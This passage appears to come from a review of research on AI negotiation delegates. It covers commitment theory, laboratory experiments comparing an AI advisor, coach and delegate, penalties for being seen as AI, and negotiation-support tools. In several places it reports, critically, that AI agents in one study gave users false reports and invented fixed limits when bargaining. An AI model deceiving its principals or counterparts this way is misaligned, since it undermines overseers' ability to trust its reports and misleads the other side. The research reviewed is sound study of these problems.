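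*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller who can bargain with a buyer herself or hire an intermediary, who may interrupt the talks to renegotiate his instructions. Because renegotiating takes time, his instructions still partly commit the seller, and she always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. The gain is smaller in markets where search is more efficient. An AI delegate may lose almost no time by interrupting, since it can notify the supervisor and carry on within a minute. If the commitment does come from the delay, a faster feedback channel weakens it.

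What the supervisor can see also matters. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, confirm that instructions have no strategic effect when both parties to them see everything and can renegotiate without friction. But they find an exception when the party who must agree to a change cannot see what the counterpart did.

In their example, a responder gets 3 from a generous offer, 1 from a mean one and 0 if she refuses the mean one. On her own she would accept a mean offer, so the proposer makes one. Now suppose that before the game she signs a contract to pay a third party a fee that drops by 1 if she refuses the offer. Refusing a mean offer then leaves her no worse off, because she saves on the fee what she loses on the offer. Once a mean offer has arrived, she and the third party could both gain by changing the contract so that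 she accepts. But the third party can't see the offer, and he refuses to change the contract because she may have received a generous offer and just want a discount. The proposer foresees this and makes the generous offer.

The result also covers an agent who bargains for a principal who isn't at the talks. If the AI system asks the director for a higher rent limit because the landlord won't move, and she has only the system's report, she can't tell whether the landlord is stubborn or the system is too eager to close. The false reports to users that Pan and colleagues found give her reason to doubt it. If she therefore turns such requests down, her limit holds. A live transcript of the talks would let her give much better feedback, but it would also make it easier for the landlord to count on her giving way. The exception isn't universal, though, because in another simple game that Gerratana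 and Koçkesen analyse, the commitment disappears even when the third party is uninformed.

### When the counterpart cannot see the instructions

In the example so far, the landlord can read the delegate's instructions. He usually can't when the delegate is a commercial AI system, so the director could claim a limit of 60 while authorising the system to settle at 45. A signed mandate of the kind Anthropic has considered could show him what she authorised on Monday, but not what she told the system on Thursday.

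In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concludes that hidden instructions cannot commit anyone to anything if everyone knows that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to work properly. Under those conditions, the Nash equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, lead to the same outcomes with or without an agent. Katz adds that the conditions typically fail. Terms that a principal wrote only to motivate her agent or share risk with him can then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a human letting agent may hold out for a high rent because his bonus depends on it. An AI delegate with exactly the same preferences as its user is closer to the case in which hidden instructions cannot commit anyone.

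The negative result is weaker than it sounds, because a bargaining game can have several Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that a party would not actually carry out. Gerratana and Koçkesen explain that hidden instructions can make such threats credible if nobody can renegotiate the instructions. In their example, fixed instructions guarantee the generous offer when they are visible. When they are hidden, either the generous offer or the mean one is possible, and the theory doesn't predict which will happen.

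Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested this in the laboratory with an ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Responders who used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see got a smaller share than those without a delegate, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. But proposers who used a delegate increased their share, whether they had to use one or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, since the proposer's offer is already final. Responders may instead be less inclined to punish an unfair offer when a delegate made it.

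These results make it hard to predict how a landlord will treat an AI delegate with private instructions. If he resembles the proposers in the experiment, he will assume the delegate is soft, so he will open with a low offer. The director might then do better to show him her limit, even though this reveals something about what she can pay.

### When somebody else has to approve

A supervisor weakens her delegate if she can approve concessions, but she can strengthen it if she might really refuse them. Schelling's examples include union officials who stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials couldn't persuade them to accept a low offer, and American diplomats whose position Congress has fixed by law.

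The political scientist Robert Putnam turned this idea into a theory of diplomacy in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). In his theory, a negotiator plays a "two-level game", in which he has to reach a deal with the other country and then win approval for it at home. The deals that would win approval are his win-set. A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but a smaller one can bring him a better deal, because he can truthfully say that he would like to accept an offer but his parliament would reject it.

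The division of 100 can show both effects. The tenant would accept anything above 20, but suppose her business partners must approve the deal and will reject anything below 50. After setting aside the partners' minimum of 50 and the landlord's of 30, only 20 is left to share. If the two sides split it equally, the tenant gets 60, the same as with tied hands. Now suppose the landlord also needs approval, from a bank that insists on 55. The two minimums add up to 105, so there is no deal, although both negotiators would have been happy with an equal split. In an example Putnam gives, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the Falkland Islands before the 1982 war, but domestic opposition in one country or the other defeated them.

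The partners help the tenant because they would actually refuse anything below 50. A director who only reserves the right to approve the final deal doesn't help in this way, because the landlord can guess that she would accept 45 at the last minute. The same applies to a veto window. The right to approve helps when the approver is harder to please than the negotiator and the other side knows it.

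This may help explain why the agents that Pan and colleagues tested earned more when a user had to approve the deal. Such an agent could say that its user would never agree, and the fixed limits that these agents invented may have worked the same way. But Pan and colleagues did not establish that such claims caused the gain, and a false limit can backfire if the other side tests it.

### Negotiators under observation

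People carry out instructions differently when they are being watched, although game theory assumes that agents don't. In the classic experiment, *Looking Tough* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979), negotiators representing other people bargained over several issues, with room for trades that would benefit both sides. Those who were watched by the people they represented bargained more competitively and reached deals worth less to the two sides together.

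*From the Field to the Laboratory*, a review of Peter Carnevale's work by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, describes what this toughness looked like in a 1981 follow-up. The visible negotiators used more threats and arguments and tried more often to raise their own status. The review adds that observation reduced cooperation even when the constituents did not hold their representatives to account for the settlement. These effects are harmful in integrative bargaining, where someone has to ask the landlord what he cares about. A negotiator who is trying to impress the director may not want to be seen asking friendly questions.

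But later experiments suggest that the effects of accountability depend on who is accountable to whom. Putnam and colleagues report 1986 research in which men became contentious when constituents were watching, whereas without an audience women were more contentious than men. *Negotiation teamwork* (1997) set teams of friends against teams of strangers and found that the strangers took a larger share of the joint profit when the teams answered to a supervisor than when they negotiated only for themselves. Bouwman, van Thiel and colleagues (2018) cite evidence that negotiators care about equal outcomes when they are accountable to each other.

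The most useful qualification comes from Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), who found in an experiment that accountability to constituents lowered the joint result when negotiators did not expect to deal with each other again, but raised it when they expected to cooperate in future. This is probably because accountable negotiators are reluctant to give ground, so if they also need to stay on good terms, they have to find trades that let both sides keep what matters most to them.

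The director could try to build the same combination into her mandate by setting a visible, fixed limit on the rent and inviting the system to consult her about everything else. The landlord could not expect to get a higher rent by waiting for her, but when he mentioned his refinancing, the system could still ask whether she would accept a seven-year term. Schelling says his essay deals only with how the parties divide what there is and leaves aside the search for mutually profitable adjustments. Live feedback is most valuable in that search.

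It is unclear whether observation makes an AI delegate tough in the same way. The delegate has no career to protect, but if it learns from a supervisor's ratings, it may learn to avoid concessions that look weak to her. Agents exaggerated their limits when they had a user, which looks rather like the toughness of watched negotiators, though the cause may be quite different.

There is better evidence that the counterpart cares whether a person is behind the machine. Putnam and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale in which participants saw an on-screen character express emotions. These expressions had a greater effect on participants dealing with an avatar, which a person controls, than on those dealing with a computer agent.

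### Questions about AI delegates and their overseers

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda covers many of these problems and includes a section on humans in the loop, because a person's reactions will help determine whether two such systems cooperate or fight.

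One of the main questions in Clifton's research agenda is when people believe an AI system's commitments, and how they behave if they do or don't. The answer may matter a lot. In a 2017 experiment by Kai Quek that Clifton cites, people playing a war game went to war much more often when commitments were not enforceable. Clifton also asks whether research on trust in machines and on automation bias can help, and how people's attitudes will change as they get used to artificial agents. No one seems to have tested the main question directly in bargaining between a person and a modern AI delegate. It has become more pressing since Pan and colleagues showed how readily agents invent fixed limits, because a landlord who has met a few invented limits will probably ignore a real one.

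Clifton notes that people usually assume others think fewer steps ahead than they do, and asks whether they assume this about computers too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Barak and Costa-Gomes used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons the game through, they all choose 0. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, so they apparently expected the models to reason further. This suggests that people will expect clever tactics from an AI negotiator, but not that they will believe it when it says it can't go lower.

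Clifton also worries about a "commitment race". In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so each has a reason to throw out his steering wheel before the other does. AI systems or their overseers may have a similar reason to make threats binding as early as possible. Letting each side see the other's preparations could make this better or worse. The two sides would be less likely to commit at the same moment, but a driver also has more reason to throw out his steering wheel when the other driver can see him do it.

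The remaining concern in the agenda is threats. A hostile party could threaten the delegate's own objectives, for instance by destroying the resources it needs to look after its overseer. Or it could threaten what the overseer values for its own sake, which Clifton thinks might be much worse. Tobias Baumann developed one proposed defence, the surrogate goal, in 2017 and 2018. The designers make the delegate care about something harmless, such as keeping a worthless file, exactly as much as it cares about what its overseer values. A threatener should then be just as willing to target the file, and nobody suffers if he carries out that threat.

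Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They showed that people who delegate a game to representatives can sometimes change the instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original ones, without predicting how the representatives would have played. Their theorem does not establish how real overseers would behave. An overseer who can step in may undo a surrogate goal just as the tenant undid her own limit. If someone threatens the worthless file, she will be tempted to tell the delegate to ignore the threat, and a threatener who expects this will go back to threatening what she cares about.

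## An experiment comparing advisor, coach and delegate

Zhu and colleagues had 243 people bargain for money in groups of three. Each group played one game with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, and the same language model filled all three roles. Such comparisons are rare. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which gave the machine authority to decide anything.

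Groups earned the most with the delegate, which gave players the least control, although more than twice as many players preferred the advisor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people lost the benefit of the model's good offers by editing or ignoring them. The evidence that groups earned more with the delegate is suggestive, but several of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with their explanation for it.

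### The chip-trading game

Each player starts with ten chips in each of four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everybody. Red, blue and purple chips have private values, which the computer draws separately for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00. The game lasts nine turns, so each player makes three offers. An offer trades some chips of one colour for some of another, such as seven red for three green. The other two players privately accept or refuse, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. Players cannot explain or discuss offers. At the end, each player earns the increase in what her chips are worth to her.

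Suppose a purple chip is worth $0.30 to Ana and $0.45 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. If Ana offers one purple chip for one green, Ben refuses because he would lose $0.05. If she offers ten purple for eight green, she gains $1.00 and he gains $0.50. A player who insists on equal numbers will never find this trade, and one who trades only one or two chips at a time will run out of turns. At the start of a four-colour game, a player has on average about 250 possible offers that would benefit her and might benefit another player.

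The researchers score a group by its scaled surplus. This is the three players' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible from redistributing the chips without leaving anyone worse off than she started. A score of 1 means that the group found every possible gain. A computer given everyone's values can calculate the maximum, but players can't be expected to reach it, because they don't know each other's values and have reasons to hide their own.

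### How people and programs play without help

The game and the human baseline come from an earlier study. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play versions with two, three or four colours. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of "Bayesian agents", programs they had written for this game. Every group contained only one kind of player.

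A Bayesian agent starts with a list of all the values the other players might place on the chips. For each possible offer, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that somebody will accept, and it makes the offer with the highest result. After every response, it removes the values that no longer fit. If Ben refuses to give eight green chips for ten purple ones, for example, the agent infers that a purple chip is worth less than $0.40 to him.

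These agents captured 74% to 80% of the maximum. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. All of them did worse as the number of colours rose.

GPT-4o matched the human score but played very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other language models readily accepted. This used up chips they could have traded for more later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they still scored higher. Qian and colleagues also found that people turned down profitable trades and never made up the loss. A better player could therefore improve on the human result in several ways, including by making larger, less even trades.

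### One model in three roles

Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from Google. The same model could not reliably propose valid trades in the earlier study, but with new instructions and a fixed answer format, only seven of 2,519 requests failed. When three copies of the agent played each other, they scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for groups of people. This is well below what the Bayesian agents achieved, though Zhu and colleagues call it superhuman.

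On every turn, each player chose in private whether to act alone or use the AI, which could help her make offers and respond to other people's. A player who used the delegate could read its reasons but could not give it instructions or change or stop its move. She could take back control on the next turn.

The model had instructions to avoid "very conservative trades", such as one chip for one, and a reminder that it had only three chances to propose. Qian and colleagues had found that people tend to make such conservative trades. No group in the experiment received this advice without the AI, so one sentence of advice might have produced some of the gain over the human baseline. The advice can't explain why the delegate did better than the advisor, because the same instructions applied to both.

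The researchers recruited 324 people and kept the 81 groups in which all three members finished. They varied the order of the roles, with 13 to 15 groups in each of the six possible orders.

### Earnings and preferences

| Role available | Group surplus | Difference from people alone | p-value | p-value after correction | Offers made with AI | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
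| None (earlier study) | 0.537 | – | – | – | – | 21% |
| Advisor | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 | 49% | 19% |

Groups with the delegate available captured about 16% more than groups without an assistant. If the delegate made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers made three comparisons, which made a chance finding more likely, so they tripled the smallest p-value. The result, 0.10, misses the usual threshold of 0.05. For individual players, the delegate's advantage was 0.028 on a baseline of 0.179, with a corrected p-value of 0.20.

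Of the 243 players, 107 said they would choose the advisor for another game and 47 said they would choose the delegate. One player who liked the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people prefer and what serves them best, and mention algorithm aversion as one possible cause.

The players may have had good reasons, though. The average bonus was $4.50, so the delegate's lead over the advisor was worth about 60 cents a game to each player. Nobody could have detected that difference after one game with each role. The researchers had deliberately avoided telling players that the model played better than people. Without evidence that the delegate was more skilful than they were, players may reasonably have wanted to check its offers.

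### The human filter

When players asked the advisor for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time. After hearing from the coach, they changed their draft offers 30.5% of the time, but kept their original decision to accept or refuse an offer 96% of the time. The 96% seems to include cases where the coach agreed with them, so it probably overstates how often they ignored advice. The delegate's moves all went through because players could not block them.

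Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's lead to the way players filter the model's advice when they use the advisor or the coach. They found that the delegate proposed larger and less even trades. Among accepted offers, the delegate's were clearly better for the receiver than those people made alone (p = 0.002), while offers made with the advisor or the coach showed no such improvement. On this account, when the model suggests trading ten purple chips for eight green ones and the player cuts this to two for two, most of the gain disappears.

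That surely happened at times, but players edited too few offers for this to explain the whole difference. They used the advisor for 55% of their offers and left 70.6% of those unchanged, so about 39% of all offers in the advisor games came straight from the model, compared with 49% in the delegate games. If the benefit rose in proportion to the number of such offers, the advisor should have added about 0.067 to the group's score, but it added only 0.006. Editing could still explain the difference if players mostly edited the model's most valuable offers. This is plausible because people used to even swaps would want to trim a large, lopsided trade. Players may also have used the advisor at different moments from the delegate.

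The trades that people made without any AI are harder to explain. In the delegate games, these trades had an average joint surplus of 3.110, which is close to the 3.200 that Zhu and colleagues report for the delegate games and significantly higher than the average for similar trades in the other games. Filtering can't explain the difference, because people wrote all of these offers themselves. Either something else improved the trades, or the players who worked alone in the delegate games were better traders.

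The simulation supports the same conclusion. People alone scored 0.537 and the model alone scored 0.595. If people only weakened the model's play, a group that used the delegate for half its offers should have scored between the two. It scored 0.621. Its lead over the model alone is small enough to be chance, but the result gives no sign that the offers people made themselves held the group back.

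In the advisor games, a table that appears in two versions of the paper gives an acceptance rate of 40.3% for players who used the AI and 49.8% for those who didn't (p = 0.011). The earlier version appears to treat these as the rates at which other players accepted these players' offers. The later version treats them as the rates at which the players themselves accepted offers from others, and suggests that advice had made them choosier. The earlier reading fits the numbers better, because the table covers 729 cases for each role, which is exactly nine offers in each of 81 groups, whereas there were twice as many responses. If that reading is right, other players refused offers made with the advisor more often than offers that people made alone. These refusals may partly explain the advisor's poor results, but the rates don't show whether they were due to the players' edits or the model's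 original proposals.

### Gains for players who did not delegate

Players who never delegated an offer also did well in the delegate games. They averaged 0.218, compared with 0.201 for those who delegated at least once and 0.179 for people in the earlier study. The p-value for non-users was 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after it. Zhu and colleagues credit about half of the delegate's total benefit to spillovers, and describe the delegate as a "market maker" whose good offers create opportunities for everyone else.

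But the players chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may differ in skill. If good players are willing to look at advice but not to hand over a whole turn, they would count as users in the advisor games and as non-users in the delegate games. Non-users would then do well in the delegate games and poorly in the advisor games even if the AI had no effect on them. Non-users in the advisor games averaged 0.162, which is below the baseline and consistent with self-selection, but the difference is well within chance.

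If good offers from others were the cause, players whose opponents delegated more often should have earned more. Zhu and colleagues tested this and found almost no relationship (an increase of 0.004 for each extra delegated offer, p = 0.44). They suggest that a few good offers may be enough. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could bar one randomly chosen member of each group from delegating and measure her earnings.

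The later version of the paper also estimates how much a player gains by using the delegate, rather than just having it available. The estimate is 0.043, about one and a half times the average gain of 0.028 across all players, because the calculation assigns the entire benefit to the roughly two-thirds of players who used the delegate for at least one offer. That contradicts the claim that about half the benefit went to non-users. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate mixes the effect of a player's own delegation with that of her opponents' delegation.

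### A baseline from another study

No group in the new experiment played without access to AI. The 0.537 used for comparison comes from games Qian and colleagues ran earlier, which differed from the new ones in several ways. Zhu and colleagues say both experiments paid $10 plus a bonus, but Qian and colleagues report a base payment of $4. The earlier players received the bonus from one randomly selected game, while the later players received the average from three. The size of the comparison group is also unclear, because the first version of *Choose Your Agent* gives it as 72 people and the later version as 216. The smaller figure seems right, since 216 includes people who played easier games with two or three colours, where scores were higher.

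Practice may also have raised scores in the new experiment. Its groups averaged 0.556 in their first game, 0.557 in their second and 0.611 in their third. The rise is not statistically significant, but it is about two-thirds the size of the delegate's supposed benefit. The earlier groups played only two games, so they had no third game to raise their average. Each role came third for about a third of the new groups, so the extra practice could have added about 0.018 to every role's score. If it did, the delegate's benefit shrinks to about 0.066, and the advisor does slightly worse than no AI.

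Comparing the delegate directly with the advisor is fairer than relying on the earlier study, because the same people played both games, with the order varied. The difference is 0.078, with a standard error of roughly 0.03, estimated from how much groups varied from one game to the next. The difference is therefore about two and a half times its standard error, which would leave it near the usual threshold for significance even after a correction for three comparisons. Players who had watched the delegate make bold offers may have copied them in their next game, which would have narrowed the gap.

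So the delegate probably did better than the advisor in this game. It is much less certain whether either improved on people playing alone. The later version of the paper is more cautious on this point and warns that its comparisons with the earlier study could reflect changes in the participants or the platform over time.

### A minute to decide

The model took 10.55 seconds on average to answer, and a player had 60 seconds for her turn. The delay did not matter with the delegate, because she had no further decision to make. With the advisor, she still had to read the suggestion, judge it and perhaps change it. Using the coach took even longer, since she had to draft an offer, wait, read the comments, revise the offer and send it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this process took 35 to 40 seconds. They acknowledge that the time pressure may have pushed people to decide quickly on their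 own, and they suggest that future experiments stop the clock while the model is working.

Time pressure can't be the full explanation, because groups with the coach scored slightly higher than groups with the faster advisor. But both differences from the baseline were tiny, so the experiment is weak evidence about which is better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a coach makes people think harder because they must come up with an offer before getting any help.

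The time limit also affected the choice of model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to answer. A two-week lease negotiation would leave time for a slower model and for the director to check its work. The human filter might have quite a different effect there, since a supervisor with more time can work out why a lopsided offer makes sense.

### Knowledge that the players could not add

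At the start of every request, the model received the player's exact chip values, everyone's chips and the history of past trades. It therefore knew as much about her preferences as she did, and she had no new information to give it and no limits to relax. According to the theory of when to ask a question, asking her would have had no value. She could contribute only her judgement of the other two players, and she had seen them make only the same offers that the model had seen.

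This is about the least favourable situation for a human supervisor. The experiment suggests that people add little when they have no private information and make results worse when they override sound calculations. It doesn't show how useful a supervisor's private knowledge would be. For example, a delegate that didn't know about the lease director's shaky client could make bold, well-calculated offers and still trade away the break clause she needs.

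The players couldn't talk to each other either. In many negotiations, what people say about an offer matters almost as much as the offer itself. A landlord may object to a one-sided proposal until someone explains that it also solves his refinancing problem. In the chip game, he would decline the offer, and the other players wouldn't know his reason.

The later version of the paper adds that the human filter might help by preserving relationships. The game scores only short-term earnings, while trust and a sense of fairness can be valuable where people work together for years. There is some evidence that players thought in these terms. When Qian and colleagues asked people about their strategies, 56 answers mentioned collaboration, often in terms of fairness or mutual benefit, although 112 mentioned maximizing profit. Neither approach was associated with higher earnings. A player who softens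 a demanding offer to keep the others friendly may be acting sensibly, but a nine-turn game gives her almost no time to recoup what she gives up. Testing this would require following the same people through many rounds and letting them refuse to deal with someone.

### Delegation with a veto window

Zhu and colleagues propose the veto window as a compromise between the control people like and the results they got from the delegate. A player would have between 5 and 30 seconds to stop the delegate's move, with 15 as the default. Before the game, the player would also set a minimum gain for each trade, a maximum number of chips and any colours the delegate must never give away. She could add general guidance in ordinary language, such as a request to avoid aggressive trades.

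Separate, ordinary software would check every offer against the numerical limits before sending it. This precaution is sensible because a language model may not follow its instructions. For example, the models that Qian and colleagues tested sometimes offered trades that would lose them money.

Zhu and colleagues did not test the veto window. It could let players filter the model's offers again, but more crudely. A player who dislikes an advisor's lopsided offer can adjust it and still trade, but if she can only veto it, she loses the offer and has to prepare another in the remaining time. In the chip game, the model's average delay and the default window would together use about 26 of her 60 seconds. But people tend to leave defaults alone, and a player who would have edited an advisor's draft may not bother to stop a delegate. The veto window's effect depends on how often people would use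 it and whether they would stop bad offers or merely unfamiliar ones.

The limits might be more useful than the veto, because a player can set them without time pressure and they apply to every offer. But she might set them badly. The delegate's accepted offers earned the proposer slightly less on average than other offers, apparently because the delegate offered the other side more to get a deal. A high minimum gain would block some of those trades. An experiment could separate the effects of the two features by giving some groups only the limits, others only the veto and others both.

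### When the others know that an AI is bargaining

In the chip game, players could not tell when an opponent was using AI. Those who received a generous, well-judged offer from a delegate assumed a person had made it. Zhu and colleagues concede that the spillovers might disappear if players knew when an opponent was using AI.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured how much players can lose when their opponents think they are AI. The 2,234 participants played in groups of three and had to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value every second, and each group played ten rounds. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players didn't know their own label, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour because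 of it.

In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. The disadvantage began with the first offers, when players labelled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI also joined slightly fewer deals (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined.

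Part of this loss went to the other players. Players averaged £0.805 in groups where everyone was labelled human and £0.768 in groups where everyone was labelled AI. In mixed groups, those labelled AI earned about 10% less than the £0.805 average, while those labelled human earned more than it. A person who sends an AI to bargain may therefore lose most when some of the others bargain in person.

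Godazgar and colleagues also told some participants that another player had delegated decisions to the AI. The researchers expected people to treat such an AI better, since a person would bear the loss. The gap was £0.148 when the AI was described this way and £0.160 when it was described as independent. The difference between the two was close to zero, though the data can't quite rule out a small effect. Neither description mentioned a person who checks each offer, as a player with an advisor does.

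The delegate's average benefit to an individual player in the chip game was about 16%, so a penalty of this size could cancel it. But in the chip game, a player who refuses a good offer because an AI made it loses money. In the other game, the number of points is fixed, so two players can exclude the third without losing anything. A landlord with two similar applicants is in much the same position as those two players, and he could give the better terms to the one who writes her own messages.

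## Experiments with live hints and displays for a human negotiator

A person can avoid this penalty by writing her own messages and keeping the AI system's help private. People have bargained in roughly this way in several experiments, where the system suggests an offer or a tactic, or shows what the counterpart might accept, and the person decides what to send.

### Suggestions on request

The Pocket Negotiator, a program from Delft University of Technology, works from an estimate of what each side wants. As the user prepares an offer, two red bars show how good it would be for her and for the counterpart. A graph shows every earlier offer and a line of deals that the program estimates to be Pareto-efficient, and she can click on the line to choose one. She can also press a button marked "suggest bid". The program advises her to accept an offer when it calculates that a better one is unlikely,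 and to leave if the two sides seem too far apart.

Aydoğan and Jonker (2023), in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, had 80 students negotiate a job contract with a program that played the employer. The contract covered six issues, including salary, working from home and a lease car, and each negotiation normally had ten rounds. Each student negotiated once with the Pocket Negotiator's tools and once without, and about half started with the tools. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

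| Students | Score without tools | Score with tools | p-value | Pareto-efficient offers without tools | Pareto-efficient offers with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (24) | 0.438 | 0.515 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Industrial engineering (22) | 0.421 | 0.440 | 0.317 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Business (34) | 0.544 | 0.565 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| All (80) | 0.478 | 0.516 | 0.0003 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

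Students scored 8% more on average with the tools, but of the three groups, only the computer scientists improved significantly. Across all three, 45 students did better with the tools and 18 did worse. The tools affected the offers much more than the scores, probably because an offer can be Pareto-efficient and still give the employer most of the surplus.

The instructions described the employer's preferences correctly in both sessions, so the tools gave the students no new information and only saved them the calculations. In a real job negotiation, an estimate of those preferences may be wrong, and the graph would then lead an applicant to inefficient offers.

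Training may matter too. The computer science and business students had seen a ten-minute demonstration and practised for 15 minutes, while the engineers had no introduction. The 11 engineers who started with the tools scored 0.375 with them, compared with 0.457 for the 11 who started without. Engineers who first used the tools in their second negotiation scored 0.506. These groups are too small to prove anything, but Aydoğan and Jonker suggest that learning to negotiate and learning the program at the same time may have confused people.

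Aydoğan and Jonker also conclude that the tools reduce mental fatigue, which they inferred from the order of the sessions and did not measure. The average score of students who had the tools first fell from 0.490 to 0.456 when they lost them, while that of students who had them second rose from 0.503 to 0.544. The researchers argue that practice alone would have raised both groups' scores, so fatigue must have lowered them and the tools must have compensated. But the benefit of the tools is enough to explain both changes. Across all 80 students, the average was 0.496 in the first session and 0.498 in the second, which gives no sign that performance declined over time, although the scores can't establish whether fatigue and practice cancelled each other out.

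In an average session with the tools, a student made about ten offers, clicked on the graph 6.7 times and asked for a suggestion 2.2 times. Nine students never clicked on the graph or asked for a suggestion. They scored 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the rest. But 0.42 is also below the average without any tools, so these nine were probably weaker or less interested negotiators to begin with.

Aydoğan and Jonker calculate that students would have done better on average by sending the program's suggestion in every round, which none of them did. In a questionnaire, students reported that they sometimes changed the suggestions or conceded more than the program advised. This resembles the human filter that Zhu and colleagues described in chip trading. However, some students in every group did at least as well as they would have by following the suggestions, and a few of them did so without the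 tools.

The researchers recommend that such programs offer advice unprompted, because users don't ask for it often enough. Their evidence for this is weak. They counted users' clicks on the graph and the button, but couldn't isolate the effect of the red bars and other information that appeared automatically.

### A hint at every turn

An earlier experiment, *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2019), did test unprompted advice. Its system helps a seller haggle with a buyer in a text chat. Despite its name, the system gives its advice before the seller has written anything, so it is closer to an advisor than a coach. It mostly recommends how to argue and leaves the price to the seller.

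Suppose the seller has listed a truck at $14,500 and the buyer offers $8,000. The system chooses its advice in four steps:

1. It identifies the tactics that each side has used so far, such as describing the product, mentioning family or offering free delivery.
2. A neural network that learned from 1,740 earlier chats predicts which of 24 tactics a human seller would be likely to use next.
3. Because a typical seller isn't necessarily a good one, a second model estimates the probability that the chat will end in a high price. The system adds each likely tactic to the record in turn and keeps it only if this probability rises.
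4. It turns the remaining tactics into an instruction, often with a sample sentence from an earlier chat.

In this case, the seller was instructed to reject the offer, propose a new price and justify it using the product description. He asked for $12,000, and he and the buyer eventually agreed on $10,750.

The second model captures only which tactics tended to accompany high prices, and those tactics may not have caused the high prices. The experiment with new sellers is therefore the real test of whether the hints work. Zhou and colleagues compared 100 chats with live hints, 100 with a short list of fixed tips and 100 with no help. They measured each price on a scale from 0 (the buyer's private target) to 1 (the listed price).

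| | No help | Fixed tips | Live hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price on the scale | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Chats that ended in a deal | 66% | 51% | 83% |
| Price proposals by the seller per chat | 1.32 | 1.08 | 1.93 |

The 59% increase in profit that Zhou and colleagues report is the rise from 0.22 to 0.35 on their scale. The truck's buyer had a target of $8,700, so 0.22 corresponds to $9,976 and 0.35 to $10,730, a price increase of less than 8%. Most sellers would still welcome that, especially as more of the chats ended in a deal.

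Surprisingly, sellers who pushed harder also closed more deals. Zhou and colleagues point out that these sellers softened a price proposal with something else, such as a side offer or a tentative phrase, 96% of the time, compared with 61% for sellers without help.

The sellers seem to have used the hints often. The system made suggestions at all but 9 of 487 turns, and sellers often copied its sample sentences almost word for word. The researchers dropped only six chats because the seller had followed less than 20% of the suggestions, which makes the system look slightly better than it was.

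The researchers posted the three versions as separate batches of tasks for online workers, so the workers may have differed from one batch to the next, which weakens the comparison. Sellers with the fixed tips did worst, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to sellers using the tips at the wrong moments. But they judged which moments were wrong with the system's own model, so sellers who follow the system will look better by that standard.

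### A display of what the landlord might accept

Sellers in those chats negotiated only the price. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) examines what changes as the number of issues grows. Thirty-two people played a tenant and negotiated with GPT-4 as the landlord over one, three, five and seven issues. They did all four negotiations without help, then four more with a display. Each negotiation could last up to 15 rounds or 15 minutes, and participants could earn a bonus worth up to $30.

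Each issue had seven options, and each side could see only its own points. For example, if the rent covered all utilities and cleaning, the tenant got 100 points and the landlord 35, the highest combined total for that issue. The middle option, which covered everything except electricity, gave them 15 points less in total, though it looked like a natural compromise. A tenant who settled for the middle option on seven issues could waste a lot of points.

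The display is a grid with a row for each issue and a column for each option. Unlike the Pocket Negotiator, the program behind it has no estimate of the landlord's preferences at the start and treats every option as equally likely to suit him. When he proposes an option, it multiplies that option's probability by 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and all the others' by 0.1. It then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. If the landlord proposes option 4 and then option 5, the probabilities change like this:

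| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
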